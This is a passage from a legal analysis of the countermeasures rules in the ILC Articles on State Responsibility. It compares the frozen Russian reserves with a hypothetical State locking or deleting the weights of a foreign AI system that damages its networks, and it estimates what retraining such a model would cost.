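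Many lawyers consider such a transfer lawful as a countermeasure. BNN Bloomberg reported on a joint letter taking this position, whose signatories included Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department. A report for the Renew Democracy Initiative, an American advocacy group, reached the same conclusion and called a transfer proportionate. The Kyiv School of Economics (2024) argued that confiscation is the only practical way to secure compensation because Russia persistently defies international courts.

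One way supporters of confiscation deal with reversibility is to define the suspended obligation narrowly. Another Just Security article, which advocates a transfer, quotes an earlier description of it as a "short-term lifting of sovereign immunity". Sovereign immunity shields a State's property from seizure abroad. The confiscating States would disregard it once and then respect it again. This argument applies the reversibility requirement only to the obligation.

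They can also point out that money is replaceable. A State that has handed over a billion euros of Russian reserves could later credit Russia's central bank with another billion, and it would make no difference to the bank which euros it received.

A further argument relies on set-off, the cancelling of one debt against another. Russia must compensate Ukraine for the damage done by the war. If the transfer reduces that debt by the same amount, Russia is no poorer than if it had paid voluntarily, and nobody needs to give anything back. One difficulty is that the debts are between different parties, because Russia owes reparations to Ukraine, while Euroclear holds money for Russia's central bank.

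The main reply is that taking title is permanent. Crawford told the Commission in 2000 that confiscation was "excluded entirely as a countermeasure because it would be irreversible". Confiscation ends the owner's right to the property. Governments can repay the money later, but that would be a new transfer, and Russia would depend on the goodwill of the States that took the assets. Paddeu likewise argues that compensation cannot substitute for lifting the measure. In her view, a State that cannot reverse what it did owes compensation because it has acted unlawfully.

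The supporters' position has some basis in history, but not much. For centuries, taking assets to satisfy a claim was the most common form of reprisal. But Paddeu finds no case since at least 1945 in which a State confiscated a responsible State's assets as a countermeasure. By the end of the twentieth century, few writers accepted such confiscation, and those who did confined it to enforcing an award by an international court or tribunal. Crawford did not always insist that a State return the very thing it had taken away. Before he became Special Rapporteur, he suggested that a State could reverse the cancellation of a licence by issuing a new one. The Commission did not pursue the suggestion.

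Kamminga (2023) takes a middle position. He considers the freeze a permissible countermeasure by States that are not themselves injured, but denies that confiscation can be a countermeasure. He thinks confiscation may still be allowed on a different legal basis, as a "lawful measure" to repair the damage, and cites recent Canadian legislation as support for such a rule.

The more basic problem with justifying confiscation as a countermeasure is that the States never expect to undo it. The argument from repayment is that they could return the money, while the argument from set-off is that they will never have to, so only the first even tries to satisfy the reversibility rule. In practice, the money is transferred so that Ukraine can spend it on reconstruction or defence, which is hard to describe as non-performance for the time being. Confiscation also uses up the means of pressure, since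 a government cannot offer to release money that it has already given away.

So far, European governments have kept the principal intact. In December 2025 the EU blocked the assets until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine (Fortune, 2025). Those two conditions closely match cessation and reparation. Russia's central bank has challenged the decision before the EU's General Court. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the bank argues that the measure violates its property rights, its access to justice and its sovereign immunity, and that the decision should have been unanimous.

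The EU also considered using the reserves to underwrite a loan to Ukraine. Belgium, where Euroclear is based, strongly opposed this, and in December 2025 the member States agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion without drawing on the reserves. In August 2026 the foreign ministers of the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden asked in a letter to reopen the question of using the reserves (Strupczewski, *Four EU countries seek to reopen debate on Russian frozen assets*). In October the Belgian prime minister told his parliament he was certain the European Commission would not propose any new operation with the assets (The Brussels Times, *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate*, 2026). On 27 November a summit ended without agreement on a further €45 billion loan for 2027. Eyal (2026) reports in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* that the leaders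 will return to the loan in mid-December.

The EU uses only the earnings on Russia's frozen cash, so it can still return the reserves themselves. These windfall profits had reached €8 billion by August 2026, according to EEAS's *EU receives €1.4 billion in revenue from immobilised Russian assets* (2026).

This restraint is limited evidence of how States understand Article 49(3), because Belgium would worry about Euroclear's solvency even without that rule. Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) reports a warning in November 2026 by Valérie Urbain, the head of Euroclear, that no amount of capital would allow it to survive a unilateral confiscation or a forced transfer. Russian assets make up more than 80 per cent of its balance sheet, and its shareholders, including the Belgian State, would be the first to have to help. The reserves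 are also a complicated precedent because most of the States holding them are not injured in the strict sense, and governments disagree on whether such States may take countermeasures. State A does not have that problem, since the AI system is damaging State A's networks.

### Whether weights are more like money or an embassy

A government can replace money because any euro is as good as another and it can always find more, but it can replace weights only while a copy exists. Weights with a surviving copy are in one respect easier to restore than most property, because the copy is identical to the original. If A copied the weights before deleting them from the cluster, it could return exactly what it took.

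Once the last copy of a model is gone, A cannot repay B as it could with money, because no treasury holds a reserve of equivalent models. The company could train a new model, but its weights would differ and so, to some extent, would its behaviour. The loss is much closer to the destruction of an embassy. Paddeu asks why the Commission considered that destruction irreversible when builders could put up the same structure again, and admits that irreversibility is a difficult idea. A plausible answer is that rebuilding is a new project, with its own cost and delay, whereas a State reverses a measure by lifting it. Retraining a model is a new project in the same sense. Crawford's replacement licence is different, because the State that cancelled the old licence can issue the new one itself, at almost no cost.

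The same command can therefore destroy either a replaceable copy of the model or the last one, and A may not know which. If the possible third copy exists, the company can reinstall the model, so the deletion does little lasting harm but may also do little to stop the danger. If it does not exist, A has stopped the system for good and created the kind of situation that paragraph 7 warns against, so on the effects reading, a more effective operation leaves A in a weaker legal position.

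The debate about the reserves does little to help State A. If Crawford was right that a State may not confiscate money as a countermeasure, even though money is easy to replace, then deleting a unique model is even more clearly impermissible. If he was wrong, most of the arguments against him still do not apply to A. A cannot repay in kind, because the model is unique. It also cannot rely on set-off, because Ukraine would receive the confiscated money, while A would receive nothing from a deleted file and B would owe A as much as before. Only the argument from a brief suspension of immunity carries over, and it depends on the obligation reading being correct.

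A has one argument that does not apply to money, because a restored model might start damaging A's networks again, whereas returned reserves do no harm by themselves. If the model could not run anywhere without causing such damage, B would have had to disable it permanently to comply, and could hardly complain of losing something it had no right to use. But this would be hard to prove, because B's duty is to stop the harm to A, and it might do that by running the model on machines with no outside connection, or by keeping the file without running it. Unless A can exclude those possibilities, it has taken more from B than compliance would have required, and on the effects reading its defence then depends on the words "as far as possible".

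## How far "as far as possible" goes

A State that has destroyed something it cannot restore will usually argue that nothing reversible would have worked. Article 49(3) allows that argument. The Commission writes in *Countermeasures*, in paragraph 9 of its commentary on the article, that the duty to choose reversible measures "is not absolute", and explains how much freedom "as far as possible" gives.

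### The rule of choice

If the injured State can choose between several "lawful and effective countermeasures", it should select one that permits it to resume performing the suspended obligation. In practice, the State first rules out measures that would be unlawful for some other reason, then those that would not work. It has to choose a reversible measure if one remains, but if only irreversible ones remain, Article 49(3) alone does not forbid them.

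Suppose State A's officials list six ways of responding to the AI system in State B:

- suspend the landing rights of B's airline;
- freeze the money that B's central bank keeps in A;
- flood the cluster's internet connection with traffic, so that the system cannot reach A's networks;
- lock the weights by encrypting them and keeping the key;
- delete the weights;
- burn down the building.

Burning down the building would amount to force, so A has to rule it out. If the damage is growing by the hour, A can probably rule out the two economic measures as well, because B's government could endure them for months. That leaves flooding, locking and deleting, and A may not delete if either of the other two would work.

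Flooding would also be ruled out if it cut off a hospital in State C, in breach of an obligation that A owes C. B could not then complain that A should have chosen flooding.

A could also block traffic from the cluster at its own border. Schmitt (2014), in *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations*, treats this as retorsion if it breaks no treaty or customary rule, because a State has sovereignty over the infrastructure on its territory. Read literally, the rule of choice covers only the choice between countermeasures, so it does not oblige A to try retorsion first. A would still be unwise to ignore the option. In *Archer Daniels Midland v Mexico* (2007), an arbitral tribunal held that a Mexican tax was disproportionate because Mexico could have achieved its aim by other measures that did not impair the protection of foreign investors. A tribunal that reasoned in the same way would ask why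 A destroyed a model when it could have filtered its own traffic.

Where the Commission's commentary has "should", Dias and Chen and colleagues write "must", which fits the "shall" of the article better.

Scholars disagree on whether A must choose the most reversible measure if several reversible ones would work. Dias holds that it need not. Deeks reports in *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures* that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts could not agree on this. The manual (2017) is a non-binding study of international law and cyber operations, prepared with CCDCOE's support. The disagreement could matter to A, which can stop flooding a connection at once but can unlock the weights only if the key works. A duty to choose the most easily reversed measure would therefore favour flooding. Dias's view is closer to the Commission's wording, which calls for any measure that permits resumption and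 does not rank such measures. Deeks would ask what is reasonable and feasible, and adds that a State can more easily show that its response was proportionate if it chose the option with the least irreversible damage.

### Permanent losses that the rule accepts

The Commission's own example of an unavoidable loss, the missed notification, is a small loss. If A holds a naval exercise without giving B the warning it promised, A can still notify B of the next one.

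Schmitt makes the same point about computers. A State that has blocked an online service can restore it, but people may be unable to do later what they wanted to do while it was down. In his view, this does not bar the countermeasure.

In both examples, the loss results from time passing while the injured State does not perform its obligation, and almost any interruption causes some loss of that kind. Neither example involves destroying something that existed when the measure began. The examples would help A if it flooded the cluster's connection and the company lost two weeks of business, but they do little to justify deleting the model.

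Deeks discusses a countermeasure that comes closer to destruction. In her hypothetical, Russian military intelligence plants malicious software in the voter rolls of twenty counties in North Carolina, and 20,000 people cannot vote. She suggests that the United States might temporarily disable a server that the Russian foreign ministry uses for communications, which she thinks would easily be proportionate. She adds that encrypting the servers so that Russia had to replace them "might be proportional, even if not reversible".

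The rule for choosing between countermeasures is stricter than that remark suggests. If temporarily disabling the server would be effective, the United States may not choose the permanent measure, even if it is proportionate. Deeks's own preference for reversible options where feasible leads to the same result. Her example also involves equipment that Russia could buy again, unlike the last copy of a model.

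Dias considers the more general argument that a cyber countermeasure is unlawful if it permanently destroys property. She does not accept it, because the ILC Articles require reversibility only as far as possible. Chen and colleagues report that their European and Chinese members agree on the rule of choice, but they do not apply it to data or machines. A can therefore cite scholars for the view that permanent damage is not always unlawful, but none of these writers approves destroying something irreplaceable.

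### Irreparable damage as punishment

Even if A has no reversible option, its measure may still fall outside Article 49(1). The Commission warns that inflicting irreparable damage "could amount to punishment or a sanction for non-compliance", which Article 49(1) does not allow. Showing that it had no alternative would not help A, because a State has no right to punish even when it has no lawful way to press for compliance.

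The Commission's use of "could" suggests that irreparable damage is evidence of a punitive aim, and that the acting State may be able to rebut that evidence. If such damage were always punishment, the words "as far as possible" would excuse only minor or unavoidable losses, such as the missed notification.

Tribunals check whether a government's stated purpose was its real one. In *Archer Daniels Midland*, the tribunal concluded from the facts that Mexico had not imposed its tax to induce the United States to comply with their trade agreement. If A deletes the weights of the system damaging its networks, it has an obvious reason other than punishment. It would have no such reason for deleting the company's unrelated models, or for deleting anything after B had shut the system down and offered compensation.

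Writing about the confiscation of assets, Dias notes that irreversible measures can put more pressure on a State and so be more effective, but may do less to restore the earlier relationship and "could easily amount to punishment". This applies with more force to deletion. Deletion is attractive to A because B cannot undo it, but it also looks punitive for that reason.

The Commission does not define "irreparable", so it is unclear whether a small permanent loss counts. If A's operation permanently ruins a disk worth a few hundred dollars, A can pay for a new one. The law of State responsibility treats compensation as a form of reparation, so A could argue that the damage is irreversible but not irreparable. This argument is reasonable for ordinary equipment, but taken further, it would let a rich State destroy almost anything it was willing to pay for. A court would probably deal with trivial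 permanent losses, such as an hour of routine activity logs, under proportionality and not treat them as punishment.

### Proportionality as a separate limit

In paragraph 7 of its commentary on Article 51, the Commission describes proportionality as "a limitation even on measures which may be justified under article 49". A clearly disproportionate measure may be evidence that the State meant to punish. But the requirement also applies when nobody doubts the State's motives. Even if A needs a particular measure to obtain compliance, the measure must be commensurate with A's injury.

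Schmitt explains that a disproportionate countermeasure is unlawful even if nothing less would persuade the responsible State to stop. In self-defence, by contrast, a State may use the force it needs to defeat an armed attack, even if that exceeds the force used against it. Schmitt also thinks a countermeasure may exceed the minimum needed to secure compliance, provided it remains proportionate and keeps to its purpose. On his view, A could freeze all of B's reserves even if freezing half might have been enough. Article 49(3) would not prevent this, because it restricts the choice between reversible and irreversible measures and does not require the mildest one.

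Tsagourias (2015), in *The Law Applicable to Countermeasures against Low-Intensity Cyber Operations*, would measure proportionality mainly against the purpose of the countermeasure. The State must pursue a legitimate aim by means that are not excessive or unnecessary for it. He cites a European Union law formula that requires an authority to choose the "least onerous" of several appropriate measures. He does not discuss reversibility, but under his test A would have to lock the weights instead of deleting them whenever both would work, since locking does less harm. If only deletion would work, A might be able to justify doing more harm than it had suffered, because Tsagourias argues that a State may need to apply more pressure than its injury alone would justify. He points to the 1978 air services dispute, in which the tribunal accepted an American measure that was more severe than the French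 one.

Governments are also divided. Dias reports that the United States, Ireland and Japan want assessments of proportionality to consider what is needed to induce compliance, and that Denmark and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts seem to agree. In 1992, Austria went further and suggested that necessity should be the "true criterion". Dias rejects this approach because it could legitimise excessive or punitive measures. She is right about what the Commission wrote, but because several governments disagree, it is less certain that customary law separates necessity from proportionality so strictly.

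The comparison with A's injury covers more than financial loss, and the Commission allows the position of other States to count. The Chinese members of Chen and colleagues' group add that the same disruption can have very different effects in countries with different levels of digital development. Deleting a model might do much more harm to a country whose hospitals and ministries all depend on it than to a country that has ten like it. Schmitt therefore expects a State to take due care before it acts, which may include mapping the system it intends to disrupt. A would need to know who else uses the model before claiming that deleting it was proportionate.

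### What counts as effective, and who decides

The rule of choice depends heavily on the word "effective", which the Commission does not define. Whether a measure is effective depends partly on what it has to achieve, which differs between the two views of "induce". On the narrow view, a freeze of B's reserves may be effective even though the damage continues for some weeks, while deletion may not be effective at all. On Dias's broader view, deletion counts as effective.

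Tsagourias supports the broader view. He adopts the legal scholar Enzo Cannizzaro's classification, which includes "executive" countermeasures. A State uses these to remove the effects of a breach and secure what it was owed without the other State's cooperation. Deleting the system's weights fits this description. But Cannizzaro's list also includes countermeasures meant to inflict a loss on the wrongdoer, which come close to the punishment that the Commission excludes, so the classification is an uncertain guide to what Article 49 allows.

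On either view, a measure that cannot achieve its purpose is unlawful. Dias infers this from the requirement that countermeasures serve to induce compliance. If A knows that the company keeps another copy abroad and can reinstall it within an hour, A cannot defend the deletion as the only measure that would work, because the deletion would not work either.

It is also unclear how well a reversible measure must work. The Commission refers to a choice between "effective" measures, not equally effective ones. A should therefore choose a reversible measure even if it is somewhat less reliable. Otherwise the rule would do little to protect computer files, since deleting them will often be at least as reliable as locking them.

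A makes the first assessment itself and bears the risk of error, as it does when deciding whether B committed a breach. Schmitt is more lenient than the Commission about mistakes over the breach. He would treat a cyber countermeasure as lawful if the State taking it was reasonably mistaken about who launched the original operation, or from where.

Effectiveness is different because it involves a prediction. If A deletes the weights without trying a lock, nobody will learn whether the lock would have held. Dias thinks a court reviewing proportionality should consider the circumstances the injured State faced when it acted. The same approach makes sense for effectiveness, provided the court also considers what A could have found out with reasonable effort.

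The Commission does not say whether a State may reject a reversible measure because it costs more. Under Deeks's test of reasonableness and feasibility, cost could be relevant. A would probably have to accept some extra expense, since a State could otherwise justify deletion just because it was cheaper. But if keeping the cluster offline would occupy all of A's cyber specialists for months and leave its own hospitals unprotected, A could fairly say that this was not feasible.

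Secrecy raises a similar problem. States have mainly invoked it when discussing advance notice. The British Attorney General argued in 2018 that international law should not require a countermeasure to expose highly sensitive capabilities, and the European members of Chen and colleagues' group would allow a State to omit notice that would reveal sensitive methods. A might extend the argument to the choice of measure, because if it locks the weights, B's engineers may be able to study the software it used.

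This argument has a weaker basis in the text. The notice requirement has an express exception for urgent measures, but Article 49(3) has none for secrecy. A State could also make the same claim about almost any cyber operation. The better approach is to count exposure only if it would make the reversible measure fail, for instance because B's engineers could use what they learned to break the lock.

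### Locking or deleting the weights

Suppose A has tried flooding the connection without success and must now choose between locking and deleting both copies on the cluster. On the effects reading, locking is reversible and deleting the last copy is not. The percentages below are invented. A estimates a 90 per cent chance that no third copy exists, in which case deletion will stop the system. Locking will stop it only if there is no third copy and the lock holds, so A multiplies the two chances, treating them as independent.

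| Chance that the lock holds | Chance that locking stops the system | Chance that deleting stops the system | Result under Article 49(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% | 90% | A must lock the weights |
| 60% | 54% | 90% | Depends on how reliable an "effective" measure must be |
| 10% | 9% | 90% | A may delete, subject to the limits on punishment and proportionality |

Because the lock has a 95 per cent chance of holding, A has to lock the weights rather than delete them. Deletion is slightly more likely to stop the system, but the rule of choice does not entitle A to the most effective measure. The possible third copy does not strengthen the case for deletion, because the company could use it to get around deletion as easily as a lock.

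At 60 per cent, the answer depends on what "effective" means. If it means that a measure will probably work, 54 per cent is just enough and A must lock the weights. If A may insist on a measure nearly as reliable as deletion, it can rule out the lock. A court might set the standard according to the stakes, and accept a less reliable measure when the AI system is slowing office computers than when it is shutting down intensive care units.

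The answer also depends on whether A could try again if the lock failed. Suppose A would then have a 50 per cent chance of getting back into the cluster and deleting the weights. Locking first and deleting only if necessary would stop the system with a probability of (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which makes immediate deletion harder to justify. A has a better case for immediate deletion if B would close the way in after the first intrusion, or if a few more hours of damage would be disastrous.

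At 10 per cent, the lock is ineffective on any reasonable definition. If nothing else on A's list would work, Article 49(3) no longer rules out deletion, and its lawfulness depends on whether it is proportionate. Suppose the AI system has only slowed A's tax offices, while the model cost billions of dollars and B's hospitals rely on it. Under the approach of the Commission and Schmitt, deletion would probably be unlawful even as the only effective option, and A would have to tolerate the damage or find another legal basis. Under the approach of the United States, Ireland and Japan, A could argue that the need to make B comply justifies the greater harm.

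If the system is shutting down A's hospitals, deletion might be proportionate on either approach. A would still have to show that it was not punishing B, which would be much easier if the weights behind the attack were the only company files it had deleted.

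## Ending a countermeasure once the other State complies

Under Article 53, State A must end even a proportionate countermeasure as soon as State B has met its duties of cessation and reparation. A can end a freeze on a bank account by releasing the money, but it is hard to see what A could end if it has deleted the last copy of a model.

### When A has to stop

B has to meet both duties. If it shuts the AI system down but refuses to pay for the damage, A may continue its countermeasures. Otherwise, the Commission reasons in *Countermeasures*, a State could cause serious harm, stop, and then refuse compensation without risking countermeasures. Some accounts of the rule would end countermeasures sooner. Denmark would allow them only while the other State continues its illegal acts, and Deeks writes in her Hoover Institution paper that the justification lasts only as long as the wrongful act.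 The difference disappears if a refusal to pay compensation counts as a continuing illegal act.

B does not have to meet every demand A makes. Once B has stopped the breach and offered compensation, the International Law Commission thinks it highly unlikely that A could continue its countermeasures merely to obtain satisfaction, such as a formal apology. It applies similar reasoning to assurances that B will not repeat the breach. A may specify in its claim what it wants B to do. The Commission's drafters included this option in 2000 because it helps the responsible State know what would settle the matter. But A's wishes do not bind B, which need not destroy the model if disconnecting the cluster is enough.

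Article 52(3) requires A to pause its countermeasure, even if B has not yet paid anything, once the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both States. B therefore cannot halt a countermeasure by bringing a case while the system is still damaging A's networks. The court or tribunal must also be ready to act, so if a treaty provides for a special arbitral tribunal, A need not pause until its members are appointed. The Commission reasoned that a court can order provisional measures, which protect A's rights during the case and make countermeasures unnecessary. If B ignores those orders or fails to appear, A may resume. Once B has fully complied under Article 53, A may take countermeasures again only in response to a new breach.

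State A can suspend a freeze or a lock and reimpose it later. Article 52(3) can forbid a deletion that A has not yet carried out, but A cannot suspend a deletion once it is complete.

### The Hormones dispute

The WTO Appellate Body relied on Article 53 in October 2008, in a long dispute about beef. The European Communities (EC) had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The WTO found that the EC had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment, and authorised the United States and Canada to suspend trade concessions to it. In 2003 the EC adopted a new directive that also banned imports. The EC believed it now had the necessary scientific basis and announced that it had complied. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their measures in place.

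The EC argued that the WTO should presume it had complied because it had acted in good faith. It also invoked Article 52(3), arguing that the breach was over and the dispute was before a tribunal. The Appellate Body rejected both arguments. It held that the presumption of good faith "attaches to the actor, but not to the action itself", so the EC's sincerity did not show that the new directive had ended the breach. In response to the Article 52(3) argument, it cited Article 53 and concluded that countermeasures may continue until the responsible State has fully complied. It did not examine each condition of Article 52(3), but the EC would have failed the first, because nobody had established that the breach had ceased.

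The WTO Appellate Body expected both sides to take their disagreement to a WTO compliance panel, which either could request. It said the EC would then have to describe its new measure clearly and show how it corrected the earlier defects. If the panel agreed and the WTO adopted its finding, the authority to suspend concessions would lapse automatically. *Suspensions*, an academic comment on the case, credits the Appellate Body's report with settling how to test compliance once a suspension is in force.

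On this reasoning, B cannot end A's countermeasure just by announcing that it has switched the system off. But A is in a weaker position than the United States and Canada were. The WTO had authorised their suspensions after lengthy proceedings, and the Appellate Body was mainly interpreting the WTO's own rule on ending them. A is relying only on its own judgement, and it bears the risk of error if it keeps the weights locked after B has in fact complied.

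The case also involved measures that were easy to end, since a government can restore a trade concession by changing its customs rules.

### Applying Article 53 to an act that is already over

Suppose A deletes the last copy of the model ten days before B complies. A might argue that it has satisfied Article 53 without doing anything more, because its intrusion ended with the deletion. This follows from the obligation reading and fits the ordinary meaning of "terminated". But it would reward A for choosing an irreversible measure. A would owe nothing under this article, whereas it would have had to return the key if it had locked the weights instead.

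B might instead argue that A breaches Article 53 on day 10 because the model is still missing. The effects reading lends this some support, but Article 53 does not contain the words "as far as possible". If it required A to undo every lasting effect, any irreversible measure that Article 49(3) had permitted would put A in breach as soon as B complied. The qualifier in Article 49(3) would help A only against a State that never complied. The Commission is unlikely to have intended this, since it accepts that some effects may outlast the reason for a countermeasure.

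One could also conclude that the deletion was never a countermeasure. The Commission calls countermeasures "essentially temporary measures" and writes that Article 53 underlines their specific character, which a measure that cannot end seems to lack. But being over does not by itself disqualify an act, because the Commission treats a missed notification as a countermeasure even though it also leaves nothing to end.

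Article 53 is more useful as a test for A to apply before it acts. A should be able to say what it would stop doing, or give back, if B complied the next day. If it cannot, it will struggle to show that it was trying to induce compliance, as Article 49(1) requires. The deletion would then be unlawful from the start, whatever B did on day 10. The words "as far as possible" may excuse a lasting effect, but not the lack of a lawful purpose.

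Article 53 requires State A to take positive steps only where its countermeasure would otherwise continue. A must therefore release frozen money or hand over a key, but it has no general duty to restore what the countermeasure destroyed. If A copied State B's model weights before deleting them and now holds the only copy, it should have to return that copy, because keeping it would continue to withhold the model from B. If no copy exists, anything A owes for an unlawful deletion comes from the rules on reparation.

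### Pressure without relief

A measure that A cannot lift is also a poor means of persuasion. OODA Loop quotes Max Smeets, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford University, as saying that "coercion is about sticks and carrots". His point is that an adversary may treat the undoing of a reversible cyberattack as a reward. If A has locked the weights, B can get the model back by complying, but if A has deleted them, the loss gives B no reason to comply because complying will not restore the model.

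A threat to delete the weights, unlike the deletion itself, can pressure B to comply. If A announces on Monday that it will delete the weights on Friday, B can save them by complying on Thursday. The Commission wants the injured State to give notice partly so that the other State can reconsider before the measure takes effect. The pressure ends once A deletes the weights. If A deletes them without warning, to prevent B from sending a copy abroad, it never applies that pressure.

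On Dias's broader view of "induce", A could reply that it did not need to persuade B, because the deletion itself stopped the damage. That reply addresses cessation but not reparation, since A cannot obtain compensation by deleting a file and has given up something it could have offered in return for payment.

A has a better reply if B has other assets. B may have doubted that A could get into its clusters or would dare to. Deleting one model removes that doubt and makes a threat to the next one credible. B then has a reason to comply, because A will leave its other models alone if it does. Poland's statement in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* gives this some support, since it includes dissuading the other State from further violations among the aims of countermeasures. Ordinary countermeasures can work in a similar way. A government whose airline has had flights cancelled can save later flights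 by complying, even though the airline never recovers the ones it has lost.

Punishment also works this way. A State often punishes to deter, imposing a harm that the offender can no longer avoid so that it will fear the next one. If that were enough for Article 49(1), the ban on punishment would exclude little except revenge. The comparison with the airline is also weak, because deleting a model does more than interrupt its use. A could usually prove that it can reach B's models by locking one instead of deleting it. It also could not lawfully threaten the company's harmless models if deleting them would be disproportionate or punitive.

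The reply works best if the harmful system runs from several clusters and no lock would hold. A could announce that it will delete one copy a day until B complies. Article 53 would then require A to cancel the remaining deletions once B complied. But only the final deletion would be irreversible, and after it A would have no copy left to threaten.

### Urgent countermeasures

State A may not have time for daily warnings. Article 52(2) allows an injured State to take urgent countermeasures before giving notice or offering to negotiate, if it needs them to preserve its rights. The Commission's examples are temporary stay orders and temporary asset freezes, both of which preserve the existing situation while the dispute continues.

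The drafting history also suggests that the exception was for holding measures. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2646th meeting* (2000) describes a scheme under discussion that July. The injured State could immediately prohibit the removal of assets from its territory, but could take "full-scale countermeasures" only if negotiations failed to settle the dispute within a reasonable time. The final text does not require the injured State to wait for negotiations to fail, but it keeps the exception for preserving rights.

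In 2001 a member of the International Law Commission objected that measures taken to preserve rights did not fit the definition of countermeasures, which could aim only to induce compliance. The final commentary lists the right to take countermeasures among the rights a State may preserve, which offers a way to reconcile the two. Freezing money keeps it within the injured State's reach for use as pressure later. Locking model weights does the same, whereas deleting them destroys an asset that the State could have held.

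A could answer that the Commission's examples are not exhaustive, since it also mentions "similar measures". The rights that A may preserve also include those at stake in the dispute, such as its right not to have its networks damaged. If the damage is growing by the hour, deletion might protect that right. This reading of Article 52(2) is fair, but it does not help A much, because A must still comply with Articles 49, 51 and 53.

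Governments appear to treat urgency the same way. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic would both allow urgent countermeasures without notice, but neither relaxes its other conditions for them.

Urgency can still affect which measures count as effective. If A needs two days to prepare a lock but only an hour to prepare a deletion, the lock may come too late. A would then have to explain why it could not flood the cluster's connection for two days while it prepared the lock.

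### State B complies on day 10

Suppose there is no third copy of the model, and A acts without notice on day 0 and informs B the next day. On day 6, B orders the company not to run the system against foreign networks and takes steps to enforce the order. On day 10, B pays A full compensation.

| Day | If A locked the weights | If A deleted the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system stops and A holds the key | The system stops and the model is gone |
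| 1 | A offers to return the key if B complies | A can offer only to take no further measures |
| 6 | A may keep the lock in place to obtain compensation, if this is still proportionate | B's order applies to a system that no longer exists |
| 10 | B pays, and A must return the key | B pays, and A has nothing to return |
| 11 | The company has its model back, subject to B's order | The company still has no model |

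If A has locked the weights, it may keep them locked under Article 53 during the four days between B's order and its payment, because B still owes compensation. But if the dispute is already before the International Court of Justice on day 6, Article 52(3) requires A to suspend the lock without undue delay, even though B has not paid.

On day 10, A must end the measure "forthwith", as the Commission puts it. If the machines can decrypt 1 gigabyte per second, each 4-terabyte copy takes about 67 minutes, so A could hardly justify keeping the key for another week. A may ask B to explain how the order will prevent more damage, much as the EC would have had to explain its new directive. But A may not keep the key to guard against a future breach, because a State cannot take countermeasures against a breach it merely expects. If the company attacks A's networks again and B knowingly allows it,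 A can respond to that new breach.

If A deletes the model, the damage to A's networks stops on day 0, so by day 10 A wants only compensation. B would gain little by paying, since it cannot get the model back. It might well refuse and demand that A pay for the model first.

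## Deleting model weights

Whether anyone can undo a deletion of model weights depends mostly on what State A leaves behind. The company in State B may still have another copy of the weights, only an older training checkpoint, only its code and data, or nothing at all. The same deletion may therefore destroy a few hours of the company's work or several years of it.

### What it would take to restore the model

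If another copy of the weights survives, the company can transfer it back to the cluster in under an hour, but getting the service running again takes longer. *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (Rowe, 2010) points out that restoring data can be slow and needs trained staff, whom the victim may not have. Some losses are permanent even if the data are restored. In Rowe's example, a computer controlling a hospital respirator stalls and the patient dies. Without a harm like that, the company loses some staff time and a few days' business.

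A training checkpoint is six times the size of the finished weights. At 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 2 trillion weights takes up about 24 terabytes. Typically, four of the 12 bytes hold a more precise version of the weight, and the other eight hold two running averages that the training software uses to decide how to adjust that weight. The checkpoint therefore contains 8 terabytes of usable weights, so the company could run the unfinished model immediately or continue training it.

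Companies rarely publish what training costs. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. Suppose the company in B spent the same. If its latest surviving checkpoint dates from four-fifths of the way through training, it has to repeat the last fifth, which would cost about $98 million and take about 20 days with 100,000 H100s. The last fifth may matter more than its share of the cost, because developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and use tools near the end.

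If only the code and data survive, the company has to repeat the whole run, which would take just over 100 days on the same 100,000 chips. The largest known data centre, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), could in theory finish in a week. Epoch AI also calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods.

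A model from 2026 would probably cost more to retrain, because training costs rise 3.5-fold each year, according to Epoch AI. Estimates for 2026 differ widely. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts individual training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while a scenario analysis, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), assumes about $1.5 billion for a single frontier run. Repeating an old run gets cheaper as chips improve. At the recent rate of improvement, the $490 million run would cost about $330 million a year later.

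If nothing survives, the company also loses the results of the experiments it used to work out how to train the model. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12 and 23 per cent of that of the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively, over roughly the following year. If the same shares applied to the company in B, repeating all of its research would cost between $2.2 billion and $5.1 billion in computing alone. The company would also have to pay research staff, whose share of development costs Epoch AI put at 29 to 49 per cent in a 2024 study of earlier models.

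The company would be unlikely to spend that much. Some of the research went into other models, and its engineers would remember which experiments had failed. Denain and Wu also note that a developer can learn from its competitors' work. The company could even start from a model that someone else has published. *Memory Scarcity* estimates that matching the previous generation's abilities this way costs tens of millions of dollars, and that the cost is falling towards single-digit millions.

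| What survives | Time to restore | Computing cost | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | An hour to copy, perhaps days to reinstall | Negligible | The same model |
| A checkpoint from four-fifths of the way through | About 20 days | $98 million | A similar model |
| Code and data | Just over 100 days | $490 million | A similar model |
| Nothing | Hard to predict, because experiments come before the final run | Up to about $5 billion, far less if it builds on a published model | A new model |

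How much these sums matter depends on the owner's budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $490 million would be less than five days' spending. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year. For a company of that size, repeating a $490 million run would use up more than three years' research computing budget, and deleting the weights might put it out of business.

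### Why retraining does not bring back the same model

Training starts from random numbers, which the software adjusts in many small steps as it works through the data. Changing the starting numbers or the order of the data leads to different weights.

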